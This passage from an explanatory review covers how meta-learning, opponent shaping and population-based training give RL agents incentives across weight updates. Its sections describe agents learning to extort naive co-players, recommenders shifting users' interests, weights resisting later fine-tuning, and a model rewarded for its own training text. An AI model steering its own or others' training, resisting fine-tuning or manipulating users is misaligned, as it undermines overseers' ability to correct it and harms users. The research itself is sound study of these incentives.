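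The outer loop trains LPG's weights η across many agents, each with its own environment and starting weights. In principle, the objective is only the expected return of the policy at the end of a lifetime, so reward lost early in training would not lower it. The lifetime return in the intrinsic-reward experiments, by contrast, counts early reward in full. In practice, because memory was limited, Oh and colleagues differentiated through a shorter window of K updates and scored the policy after each window.

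This outer gradient credits only the actions of the policy at the end of the window. It differentiates through the weight updates but leaves out how the rule affected the data that earlier policies collected. It also has no lifetime value function to estimate gains after the window. An update rule that encouraged early exploration could still emerge if the benefit appeared within K updates, but this outer loop is less suited to finding it than the one used for intrinsic rewards.

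LPG did learn to pass information about rewards across updates within an episode. The agents updated every 20 steps, while most training episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, so the information often had to pass through many updates. The predictions, y, came to work like a value function. In small grid worlds, they were high near rewarding squares, and the high values spread outwards to neighbouring squares. A simple network could recover the true value of a state from y almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate.

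These predictions were important for performance. LPG beat a standard actor-critic on most of its 15 training environments. A version that used an ordinary value function and learned only the policy part of the rule did much worse than the full LPG and was not clearly better than the actor-critic. LPG trained only on these toy tasks, but it could also train agents to play some complex Atari games.

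Unlike the recurrent reward network, LPG has no running record of an agent's lifetime, but the agent's weights and the predictions they produce do persist. A learned rule could in principle use those predictions to mark states the agent had visited and then favour unmarked ones. In the grid-world analysis, however, the predictions were closer to ordinary reward predictions.

### DiscoRL

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues scaled this approach up. As in LPG, the agents choose actions and also make predictions that have no fixed meaning. A neural network called the *meta-network* uses an agent's predictions and rewards to define the loss that trains both its predictions and its choice of actions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the update rule is random at first.

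Hundreds of agents train in parallel in their own environments, all using the same meta-network. Each agent updates its weights to reduce the loss that the meta-network defines. The outer loop then estimates how well the agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network's weights. Engineers can then use the finished rule to train new agents. Differentiating through the agents' updates takes so much memory and computation that the team needed techniques such as storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the others.

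The team named the resulting rules after their training environments. They learned Disco57 from the 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents on two benchmarks that the outer loop had not used. These were ProcGen, which consists of procedurally generated games, and DMLab-30, which consists of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They learned Disco103 from all three benchmarks. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. It improved when the training environments were more numerous and varied, and it could train larger agents on more data than the outer loop had used.

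The discovered predictions identified upcoming events on what the team calls moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy's actions would be. The second kind concerns the agent's own future behaviour, but it need not involve later training. A policy can be more random in some states than in others without any change to its weights, so predicting which states lie ahead would be enough. Making such predictions is also different from having an incentive to bring about particular updates.

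As with the Atari results for tuned discounts, we cannot tell from these scores whether the rule makes agents give up reward early in training to do better later. An experimenter could test this by using DiscoRL to train agents in Random ABC and counting how often they try A when only C is known.

Meta-gradients are only one way to find such rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several approaches, including evolution and having language models propose code, and used them to learn algorithms for different parts of reinforcement learning. They assessed performance in training and on new tasks, interpretability, the amount of data needed and training time, and wrote guidelines for choosing a method.

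The choice also affects incentives. If agents train for long enough before they are scored, evolution could favour rules that encourage early exploration even where LPG's truncated gradient would not. An engineer could look for an explicit exploration bonus in a rule written as code, but would need behavioural tests to find out whether a neural update rule encourages exploration.

### How much horizon a policy can inherit

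A learned reward can lead a policy to act for benefits beyond the horizon of its own return. In the cooperation game, a bonus of 1 for cooperating would make the immediate reward reflect the full benefit in the next round. If the learned reward for each action included that action's effect on all later rewards, a policy trained with a discount of zero could follow a plan whose benefits came thousands of steps later.

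The limits come from the outer loop, which must measure or estimate the later benefit. The reward network must also receive enough information to identify worthwhile sacrifices, and the policy must learn from the reward quickly enough to act in time. In the intrinsic-reward experiments, policies with a horizon of about ten steps, ending with the episode, acted in ways that were beneficial over an outer horizon of about 100 steps and many episodes.

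A direct test would set the policy's discount to zero in Random ABC and train the reward network on lifetime return as before. The policy would then learn only from each step's immediate reward. If it still tried A before settling on an object, the influence of later steps and episodes on its behavior would have come entirely through the learned reward. The published comparison varied only the outer horizon and left the policy's discount at 0.9.

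Another test would make exploration useless by drawing new rewards for A and C after every episode. An experimenter would then compare two groups of policies:

- If new policies trained on the original reward network, now frozen, they should still try A, because the network would still reward them for it.
- If the outer loop retrained the reward network in the changed world, the network should learn to favour C from the start, and the policies should stop trying A.

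This would separate the component that responds to later benefits from the component that carries out the behaviour. For a policy trained only on the frozen intrinsic reward, the first result is close to guaranteed, because the policy's update does not depend directly on extrinsic reward. The test would be more informative for agents like LIRPG, which train on both rewards and keep their weights as the reward changes. If such a policy kept exploring after the experimenter removed the learned reward, the habit would be stored in its weights, but that would not show that those weights had received credit for later episodes.

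What the policy does may matter more to a designer who relies on short horizons than which part of the system has the incentive. If a recommender's return ends after each session, tuning γ cannot teach it to change users' tastes for the sake of later sessions. But an outer loop that tuned the reward on months of engagement could teach it to do so, by rewarding taste-changing recommendations within each session.

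## Experiments in which the outer loop trains the policy's weights

The outer loops described so far mostly tune a discount, a reward or an update rule, while an ordinary inner loss trains the network that acts. Other algorithms apply the outer gradient to the acting network itself. The weights that choose actions can then get credit for what happens after an update, so the policy itself can develop a cross-update incentive.

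### Starting weights trained for return after an update

In MAML, the outer loop trains the policy's starting weights θ. For each task, the inner loop adapts θ into θ′ using one or more policy-gradient updates on the policy's own experience. The adapted policy then attempts the same task, and the outer loop changes θ to raise the adapted policy's return. The algorithm discards θ′ and starts the next tasks from the new θ.

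Reward earned before the update doesn't count towards this outer objective and matters only because it sets the direction of the inner update. In principle, MAML should therefore favour starting weights that earn less reward before the update whenever the resulting experience makes the update more useful.

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind the left or the right door, with equal probability, and a third option always gives 0.6. The agent chooses once, updates, and chooses again. If it found the prize, the update makes it return to that door. Otherwise it takes the third option. Let e be the probability that its first choice is a door. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.1e on the first choice and 0.6 + 0.2e on the second. Ordinary training on the first choice lowers e, while an outer loop that scores the second choice should raise it.

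Once the first choice is recorded, however, e has no further effect on the second. A higher e helps only through the data, by making the agent more likely to find the prize before the update. An outer gradient that omits the path through the data is zero, so the agent gets no credit for trying a door.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm called E-MAML to supply the missing credit. It averages the adapted policy's return over the experience that the starting policy might collect. With τ as the experience before the update and τ′ as the experience after it, the product rule gives the same two kinds of term as in the earlier derivation:

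∇_θ J = E[ R(τ′) ∇_θ log π_θ′(τ′) + R(τ′) ∇_θ log π_θ(τ) ]

The first is MAML's own gradient, and the second is the score-function term, which ignores what the early actions earned at the time.

Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, agreed that early actions should get this credit but objected to its form. They treat the inner update as an average over all the experience the policy might collect, which turns the second term into

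α ∇_θ log π_θ(τ) [ R(τ) ∇_θ log π_θ(τ) · R(τ′) ∇_θ′ log π_θ′(τ′) ]

The dot product is large when the update from τ points in a direction that raises the later return. An early trajectory therefore gets credit for how much its own update helps, whereas E-MAML credits it with the adapted policy's full return.

On average, the two terms agree to first order in the step size α. For small α, the return after an update is roughly the return the policy would have earned without the update, plus α times the same kind of dot product. The first part does not depend on the batch, so in E-MAML it contributes only noise. Rothfuss and colleagues also put a factor α in front of E-MAML's term, which the product rule does not produce. Choosing between the two terms involves the trade-off between gradient bias and noise that Vuorio and colleagues and Liu and colleagues disagree about.

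The original MAML code gave early actions no credit for improving the policy's later update. Rothfuss and colleagues attribute this to a common omission in automatic differentiation, because MAML's objective, as written, implies the missing gradient term. The policy's incentive to explore for its own later update therefore depended on how the programmers estimated the gradient, and they left it out by mistake.

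### Whether the policies learned to explore

Stadie and colleagues built a test called Krazy World, a grid with eight types of tile. Some give reward, some kill the agent, and others block it, make it slide or require a key. The colours and the rules of movement change from one world to the next, so an agent must learn what each tile does. The researchers trained agents on 32 worlds at a time and tested them on 64 others after a single update.

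E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million steps, but MAML eventually reached a comparable score. E-MAML was also the most consistent at trying every tile type in a new world. Stadie and colleagues had expected E-MAML's extra term to encourage exploration, but they say it is still an open question whether it does. MAML's similar final score supports their caution, since MAML does not credit early actions for the data they produce.

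A simpler experiment by Rothfuss and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. An agent moves on a plane and has to reach one of four corners. The correct corner changes from task to task, and the agent receives a reward only when it is close to it. It makes three updates per task. The experiment compared three ways of estimating the outer gradient:

| Estimator | Credit for early data | Behaviour before the update | Result |
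|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAML | None | No useful search | Fails the task |
| E-MAML | Return after the update | Long, random paths | Slightly misses the target |
| LVC | Effect on the average update | Visits all four corners | Solves the task |

This is the most direct evidence so far of a cross-update incentive in the weights of a policy. The network that chooses the actions learned to tour the corners when the outer gradient included credit for the data. Touring may not involve much sacrifice, though. An agent that goes to one corner and stays there collects reward in a quarter of tasks, while an agent that tours the corners collects a little in every task. The door example, where exploring lowers the first reward, would be a stricter test.

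On six simulated-robot tasks, MAML and E-MAML performed about equally well and LVC did better. DiCE, which estimates the same target as LVC with less bias, learned slowly, and the relative standard deviation of its gradients was on average 60% higher than LVC's. These tasks are a weaker test of exploration, because almost any early movement produces an informative reward when the agent only has to learn whether to run forwards or backwards. Stadie and colleagues dismiss the half-cheetah, one of the robots, as a weak benchmark because an agent can learn to run with it in a few gradient steps from a random start.

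Designers can also give the two roles to separate networks. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method in which an outer loop trains an exploration policy across tasks, while a second policy learns each task from scratch. A fixed schedule determines which policy acts, favouring the exploration policy early on. The outer loop then credits the exploration policy's weights for supplying experience that trains the second policy's weights.

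### Anticipating another agent's update

LOLA, introduced by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trains a policy to influence somebody else's update. In games with several learners, a *naive* learner treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent instead assumes that its opponent is about to take one policy-gradient step, and it adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. With δ as the agent's step size and η as the opponent's, agent 1 changes its weights by

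δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, and the subscript on ∇ shows which agent's weights the derivative is with respect to. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's weights change agent 2's update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in agent 2's weights affect agent 1's expected return.

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 points. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but a player always earns more in that round by defecting.

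Suppose agent 1 defects unless the opponent cooperated in the previous round, in which case it cooperates with probability q. The opponent cooperates with probability p. Their long-run returns per round are

V₁ = 2p − qp and V₂ = 2qp − p

The slope of the opponent's payoff in p is 2q − 1, so the opponent learns to cooperate only if agent 1 reciprocates more than half the time. Agent 1's ordinary gradient on q is −p, because reciprocating lowers its own payoff and has no effect on a fixed opponent. A naive agent therefore lowers q, and the opponent eventually learns to defect. LOLA adds 2η(2 − q) to agent 1's gradient. At p = q = 0.5 the total is −0.5 + 3η, which is positive for any η above 1/6, so the agent learns to reciprocate. It benefits from this only after the opponent has updated its weights.

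Foerster and colleagues ran this game 50 times with richer policies, which had a separate probability of cooperating after each combination of previous moves. Naive learners ended up defecting against each other. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, and so cooperated. In a round-robin tournament against other learning algorithms, LOLA earned the highest average return.

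The algorithm estimates the second term from play by multiplying the opponent's return by the log-probability gradients of both agents' actions. This credits agent 1 for actions that shaped the opponent's training experience. The credit therefore follows a path through the data, although the data train the opponent's weights. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions excluded agents that exploit this kind of indirect effect, but LOLA is designed to produce them.

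LOLA gives the agent no such credit for influencing its own next update. That would require the agent's own Hessian, ∇₁∇₁V₁, as in MAML. A LOLA agent could therefore become skilled at steering its opponents' training without gaining an incentive to steer its own.

The look-ahead also assumes that the opponent updates its weights as a naive learner. If an experimenter froze the opponent's weights, the formula would still reward agent 1 for reciprocating, even though reciprocating would bring it no later benefit. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

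### Returns that span another agent's learning

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, obtained a similar incentive without differentiating through anyone's update. Their agent plays a series of episodes against a naive learner that updates its weights after each one. The agent keeps its own weights fixed during the series and remembers the earlier episodes. Its return covers the whole series, so an ordinary policy gradient credits its early actions for their effect on what the co-player later learns.

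The naive learner trains on a batch of B parallel games, which complicates this credit. A single action has only about 1/B of the influence on the learner's update, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in all B games. Meulemans and colleagues show that the correct credit for an action is

(1/B) × (rewards still to come in this episode of this game) + (1/B) × (rewards in all later episodes, summed over all B games)

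An algorithm that treats each game separately leaves out the effect on the other games, so it underweights the co-player's learning by a factor of B. In the experiments, agents trained with such an algorithm defected from the start, as did agents trained with M-FOS, an earlier method with a similar imbalance.

Correctly trained agents learned to *extort* naive learners. They cooperated just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the learner, kept more of the gains for themselves, and exploited the learner towards the end of the series. Influence over another agent's training is therefore not cooperative in itself, and the outcome depended on who else was in the training group:

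- Agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they then trained against each other.
- Agents trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players also learned to cooperate.
- Agents trained only with other learning-aware players from the start could not escape mutual defection.

In the last case, no agent changes its weights during a series, so none can observe how its behaviour affects another's learning. An agent can have an incentive to shape updates only if updates occur, and this comparison comes close to testing what happens without them.

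The same analysis explains why LOLA agents cooperate with a short look-ahead but not with a long one. With a short look-ahead, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to extort. With many look-ahead steps, the imagined opponent becomes a naive learner that is easy to shape, so both agents try to extort each other and both earn little reward. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against a LOLA policy with 20 look-ahead steps, the policy extorted it.

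They also tested a game called CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river. Players can freeze each other for a few steps. The learning-aware agents led naive players to do more of the cleaning and freeze less. The naive players still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods.

All of these results concern a co-player's updates. The learning-aware agent updates its own weights only when the series ends, and its return counts no rewards after that point, so it isn't rewarded for influencing its own next update.

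*Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) trains starting weights for nine vehicles that negotiate a motorway merge, and scores them after every vehicle has taken one gradient step. One vehicle's starting weights could affect its own step and those of the other eight. Both effects enter the exact outer gradient through a Hessian, which the algorithm omits to save computation, as first-order MAML does. The remaining gradient credits each vehicle's weights only for being carried over into the adapted policy, not for influencing any vehicle's update. The trained vehicles adapted faster than vehicles with ordinary pretraining, so good starting points alone were useful here.

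### Language-model agents that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) repeats this kind of experiment with a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each agent reads a description of the game and answers with a single token that stands for its move. Training adjusts a small set of added weights.

A *trial* consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, run in five parallel games. The naive agent updates after each episode. The other agent, the *shaper*, updates only at the end of the trial and maximises its reward over all five episodes. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each pair has occurred. The shaper receives no direct information about the naive agent's weights, so it must infer from the counts how the naive agent is changing.

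Two naive agents ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that shapers steered their opponents into exploitable behaviour in this game and two other competitive games, and into better joint outcomes in cooperative ones. The incentive to shape opponents came explicitly from a return that spanned the opponent's updates and a prompt that summarised earlier episodes. The baseline agents had neither, so the comparison can't show whether the longer return or the added information mattered more. Testing a naive agent with the same summary in its prompt would separate the two effects.

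### Rewarding a model for the effect of its own training text

Zweiger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, turn this kind of credit on a model's own weights. The model writes a text, training fine-tunes the model on that text, and the model's reward is how well it performs afterwards. If S(θ′) is the score after fine-tuning, a policy gradient on this reward has the form

E[ S(θ′) ∇_θ log π_θ(text) ]

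This is the second term of E-MAML, with written text in place of a trajectory. It follows the gradient path through the data and treats fine-tuning as part of the environment, so there is no need to differentiate through the fine-tuning.

Suppose a model can either copy out a passage or list its implications. Fine-tuning on the copy raises its score on later questions to 40%, and fine-tuning on the list raises it to 50%. If the model writes the list with probability p, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.1p, so training raises p. The list earns more reward only because of what fine-tuning on it does to the model. If the experimenter skipped the fine-tuning and removed the text from the model's context, both texts would earn the same score and training would no longer favour the list.

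This case fits the definition of a cross-update incentive more closely than LOLA does, because the same network writes the text and undergoes the update. The training also explicitly rewards that network for producing good training material. The model would have the same incentive in its ordinary answers only if they also went into the training data and its reward depended on performance after the next update.

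### Weights trained to withstand later fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training uses an outer loop for nearly the opposite purpose to MAML's. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) train weights to keep a property through later fine-tuning. Whoever fine-tunes the model supplies the data, so the model has no influence over it, and any credit flows along the path through the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each update by an attacker closes a tenth of the distance between that weight and the attacker's target. After K updates, 0.9^K of the distance remains, which is 35% after ten updates and 0.003% after a hundred. The outer loop can start the weight further away or find a region where the attacker's gradient is weaker. If each update there closes only a hundredth of the distance, 37% remains after a hundred updates.

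But that protection only delays the attacker. After a thousand updates, only 0.004% of the distance is left, and an attacker can restore the original speed by multiplying the learning rate by ten. Large networks may have better ways to resist updates than a single weight does, but an outer loop rewards resistance only to the updates it simulates. A convincing test therefore has to include longer attacks, other learning rates and other data.

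The example also shows that weights can resist training without the policy acting to resist it. A weight in a flat region changes slowly whatever the policy does. The outer loop has built a benefit across updates into the weights themselves, so the policy doesn't need to act to obtain it.

### Longer returns without an update

Some agents learn across episodes without changing their weights. Hoppmann and Scholz divide meta-learning methods into those based on gradients, such as MAML, and those based on memory, such as RL². RL², the recurrent baseline in the intrinsic-reward experiments, keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next, and an action in the first episode can receive credit for a reward in the fifth. The designers chose this horizon explicitly, and an ordinary policy gradient is enough to train for it.

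In Krazy World, the longer return did not reliably produce exploration. RL² scored poorly, and its results varied widely between runs. Stadie and colleagues found that agents typically found one goal square and then stopped exploring. RL²'s objective credited exploration for later rewards, but the immediate reward was easier to learn from. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but the agents did not pursue it.

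Stadie and colleagues then set the rewards from the exploratory episodes to zero when computing the policy gradient, although the network still received them as inputs. This version, E-RL², overtook E-MAML after about 14 million steps and achieved the best final score. In a second test, it also solved many of the 20×20 mazes, which RL² solved only sporadically. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that ignoring early rewards in this way leaves the agent with fewer rewards to learn from.

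An E-RL² agent and an E-MAML agent may behave alike, since both give up reward at first and do better afterwards. Two interventions would distinguish them. Erasing the hidden state between episodes removes the benefit of early exploration only for E-RL², while skipping the weight update removes it only for E-MAML. Only the E-MAML agent has a cross-update incentive in the sense used here.

Memory can also replace the co-player's updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train each agent, a sequence model, against a varied set of co-players. The agents learned to adapt to whoever they faced within a single episode. They became aware of a co-player's learning without a built-in model of how it learns, and without being divided into fast naive learners and slow learning-aware ones.

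That result is relevant to how such incentives might arise unintentionally. When a co-player learns within the episode, the reward for influencing what it learns also arrives within the episode, so standard training can reinforce that influence without an algorithm designed to account for what happens after a weight update. An agent's incentive to influence its own later weights has no equally simple way to arise. In the experiments above, it appeared only where designers scored the policy after an update and assigned the credit to the weights that had acted before it, and the error in the original MAML code was enough to remove it.

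These experiments show that a policy's weights can acquire cross-update incentives, but not how often ordinary training produces them. For that to happen by accident, some part of the training process would have to favour weights for their later effects. Population-based training, which copies the weights of the highest-scoring agents, is one candidate.

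## Tests designed to reveal incentives across episodes

Krueger and colleagues ran the published experiment that comes closest to testing for incentives across episodes. They applied population-based training (PBT) to learners that train only on their immediate reward or error, and checked whether the learners began to accept worse immediate results for better ones later. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had raised the concern in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a year before the full study.

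### Why copying weights matters

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT, which tunes settings during training. Each member of the population trains by gradient descent with its own settings. When a weak member copies a stronger one, it changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues gradient training from the copied weights.

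In population-based training (PBT), the score that decides which members to copy can differ from the objective they train on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two workers that each have to bring a pair of numbers from 0.9 to zero. One worker's gradient reduces only the first number and the other's reduces only the second, so neither can finish alone. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its gradient, they reach the optimum. Most of the gain comes from the copying. In the same way, PBT can favour weights that bring later rewards, even if every gradient step is myopic.

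Krueger and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) to tune only the learning rate in their two basic tests. In the cooperation game, tuning the learning rate can at best stop the drift towards defection. But PBT also copies weights between agents, so it can spread a cooperative policy directly.

Jaderberg and colleagues separated the two effects in one experiment, on tasks in a three-dimensional world. One version copied only weights, and another copied and varied only settings. Copying weights alone improved scores somewhat, and the full method did best. They compared scores, so the experiment did not test whether either version favours giving up reward now for reward later.

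### A prediction task with a hidden shortcut

In the first of the two basic tests, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state is 1 and zero when that state is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for y₂ exceeds 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. Raising the second prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error but removes σ² from the next one, which lowers the total error over many steps if σ² is greater than 0.25. Gradient descent does not account for this reduction, which appears one step later in the error on the other number, so it moves the second prediction back towards zero.

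Ordinary gradient descent almost always passed the test. With PBT and a large population, learners often failed it by keeping the second prediction above 0.5. PBT scored them only on their loss in the last step of each interval.

The tuned learning rate is an unlikely explanation. A high rate makes the predictions jump around with the latest targets, so they sometimes exceed 0.5 by chance. With a learner that moves halfway to each new target, this would happen about 19% of the time. But a high rate also makes the predictions for both numbers less accurate, and on average the added error is always larger than the reduction from lower variance, whatever σ² is. A very low rate could at most preserve a prediction that had started above 0.5. PBT can spread a high second prediction directly from one learner to the rest by copying weights, because the two predictions are the learner's only weights.

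### The dilemma against one's past self

The second basic test is the one-parameter cooperation game, in which cooperating loses the agent half a point now and earns it a point in the next round. The agent updates with REINFORCE and a discount of zero, so it should learn to defect. PBT scores each agent on its reward in the last round of the interval.

Without PBT, the agents almost always defected. With it, they often cooperated, and they did so more when the population was larger and copying steps were more frequent. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

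A larger population is more likely to start with an unusually cooperative policy. Given how the experiment draws the initial θ, the most cooperative of ten policies typically cooperates about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. Short intervals let PBT copy such a policy before the policy's own updates teach it to defect. Noise in the updates also produces new cooperators. For example, after two defections in a row, the reward is −1/2, and the update makes defection less likely even though the average update makes it more likely.

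PBT led to cooperation even when it copied agents after every round. To show how the correlation between an agent's policy and its previous action could cause this, Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that always cooperate until one switches to defection. After each round, the best agent's policy replaces the worst one's, and there are no inner updates. They trace the first two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats. Applying the same rules for longer gives a different ending:

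| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Other three | Copying step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 2 |
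| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No change |

Defecting earns the top score only in the round after cooperation. A copied defector soon loses that advantage, and the cooperators then score higher.

The REINFORCE outer loop produced cooperation only at intervals longer than one round. Because it adjusted the policy parameter θ itself, this result is direct evidence that an outer policy gradient can give a policy a cross-update incentive. But as Krueger and colleagues describe it, this outer loop credits past actions for later rewards instead of differentiating through the inner update. They did not run a version that adjusted only a setting.

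### How far ahead selection can look

Short intervals between copying encouraged cooperation in the dilemma because the benefit arrives after a single round. When a benefit takes longer than the interval, frequent copying tends to remove the agents that gave up reward for it.

Population-based training (PBT) selects agents by their performance at the end of each interval, so it also has a short-horizon bias. Frequent copying favours lower learning rates and less exploration, which bring quick gains, but the whole population can get stuck. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulated robot control in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) also describes PBT as greedy and warns that performance can suffer later in training.

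Doulazmi and colleagues divided 32 agents into four groups. The fastest group copied agents every million environment steps, and the slowest every 50 million. Agents could also move between groups. This setup raised long-run performance, even in runs that did not tune any settings, because copying spreads the weights of agents that happened to learn well.

A slower group can also retain agents whose sacrifices take longer to bring benefits, so a change meant to improve performance can widen the range of incentives that PBT reveals.

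### Cooperation without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning sometimes fails the dilemma test even without an outer loop. Their agent had a discount factor of zero. It averaged the rewards that followed each action and took the action with the higher average, except that it chose at random 10% of the time. In three of the five runs they show, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

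The agent does not observe its previous action, so its average reward for each action mixes rewards earned after cooperation with rewards earned after defection. If both histories were equally common, defection would have the higher average by half a point. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its rewards for cooperating follow cooperation, and many of its rewards for defecting follow defection.

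Suppose the agent currently prefers to cooperate. If 10% of its choices are random, it cooperates 95% of the time, and cooperating earns about −0.05 on average. Its occasional defections mostly earn +1/2, so the average for defection rises until the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defection then earns −1/2 a round, which lowers that average until the agent switches back. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed close to −0.07.

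The result depends on contrived starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory, of a defection that earned −1/2, and started the first round as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup the agent always learned to defect, and even with it only 10 of 30 runs became mostly cooperative. Cooperation did persist when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds.

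Non-myopic behaviour can therefore arise without an outer loop, even with a discount of zero. REINFORCE avoids this particular failure because, on average, its update compares the two actions after the same history, whereas the Q-learning agent compares averages from different histories. If the Q-learning agent could observe its last action and kept separate averages for after cooperating and after defecting, defection would have the higher average in both cases.

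### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to remove these incentives. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the learner that takes its place gets the extra point. This puts the cooperator at a disadvantage under PBT, because cooperating lowers its own score and raises a competitor's.

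Swapping brought failures close to the baseline in both basic tests. It also worked against the REINFORCE outer loop, and no Q-learning agent became mostly cooperative with it. Swapping was less effective with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and copying after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain these cases, but PBT could spread a cooperative policy by luck in such a small population.

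The method assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another. It also needs more learners than there are steps between outer updates. With ten learners and an interval of 100 steps, each learner would return to the same environment every ten steps. This does no harm in the dilemma, where an action's effect lasts only one round, but a learner might still benefit from a change that lasted longer.

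### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment models a news service with ten user types and ten article types. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article that user will click. The network chooses an article for the top position by sampling from its prediction.

The chosen article makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interests them, and increases their interest in its topic. The network trains only on predicting clicks, but it can become more accurate if the users become easier to predict.

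In this experiment, PBT replaced the weights of the least accurate networks in a population of 20 with those of the most accurate every ten steps. It tuned no settings, so any effect of the outer loop came from selecting weights. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of selection on weights than either basic test.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds. With PBT, the networks became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of user usually dominated after a few hundred steps.

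More accurate recommenders might change their users more with or without PBT, so comparing networks at equal accuracy is more informative. Networks trained with PBT caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong networks can detect the incentive that PBT reveals.

The pattern held across settings as long as the user types started about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. In the main runs, the rate of change was 0.03 for the mix of users and 0.003 for their interests.

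Context swapping had little effect on how much users changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this environment because the user populations diverge, so a network may be swapped into a population that needs different recommendations.

The failure might also weaken the evidence for an incentive. If PBT increased the change in users because networks benefited from their own influence, swapping should have reduced that change by removing the benefit. Some of the extra change may have another cause. For example, a network might score well because its users happened to become uniform, and PBT would then copy its weights whether or not they had caused this. The basic tests give stronger evidence because the later benefit in those tests has one known source and swapping largely removes the behaviour.

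### A planner or a set of habits

Researchers disagree about what this kind of selection would produce in a more capable system. Suppose an outer loop keeps copying the recommenders with the best results over a year. The copied recommenders might predict the long-term effects of each recommendation and choose accordingly, or they might have behaviors that raised yearly results in training, without predicting anything about the year ahead.

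The argument for habits is that selection reinforces what has already worked. A planner does better only if it can estimate the value of its options well, and when it searches for the highest estimate, it tends to find options it overrates. Even strong Go programs misjudge some positions badly enough for an opponent to exploit the errors. Planning also takes computation.

People who expect systems to plan reply that habits adapt too slowly. A system that relies on habits has to do badly in a new situation before training can correct it, whereas a planner can work out the consequences in advance. Faulty estimates also hurt systems that don't plan, and the strongest Go programs do plan. If designers add population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop around a program that already plans, the program will still plan.

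Another objection to predicting planners from their advantages is that training might never produce one, even if a planner would earn the highest score, because training has to reach it through a series of changes to existing weights. How likely training is to produce a planner depends on the network and the training method as well as the reward.

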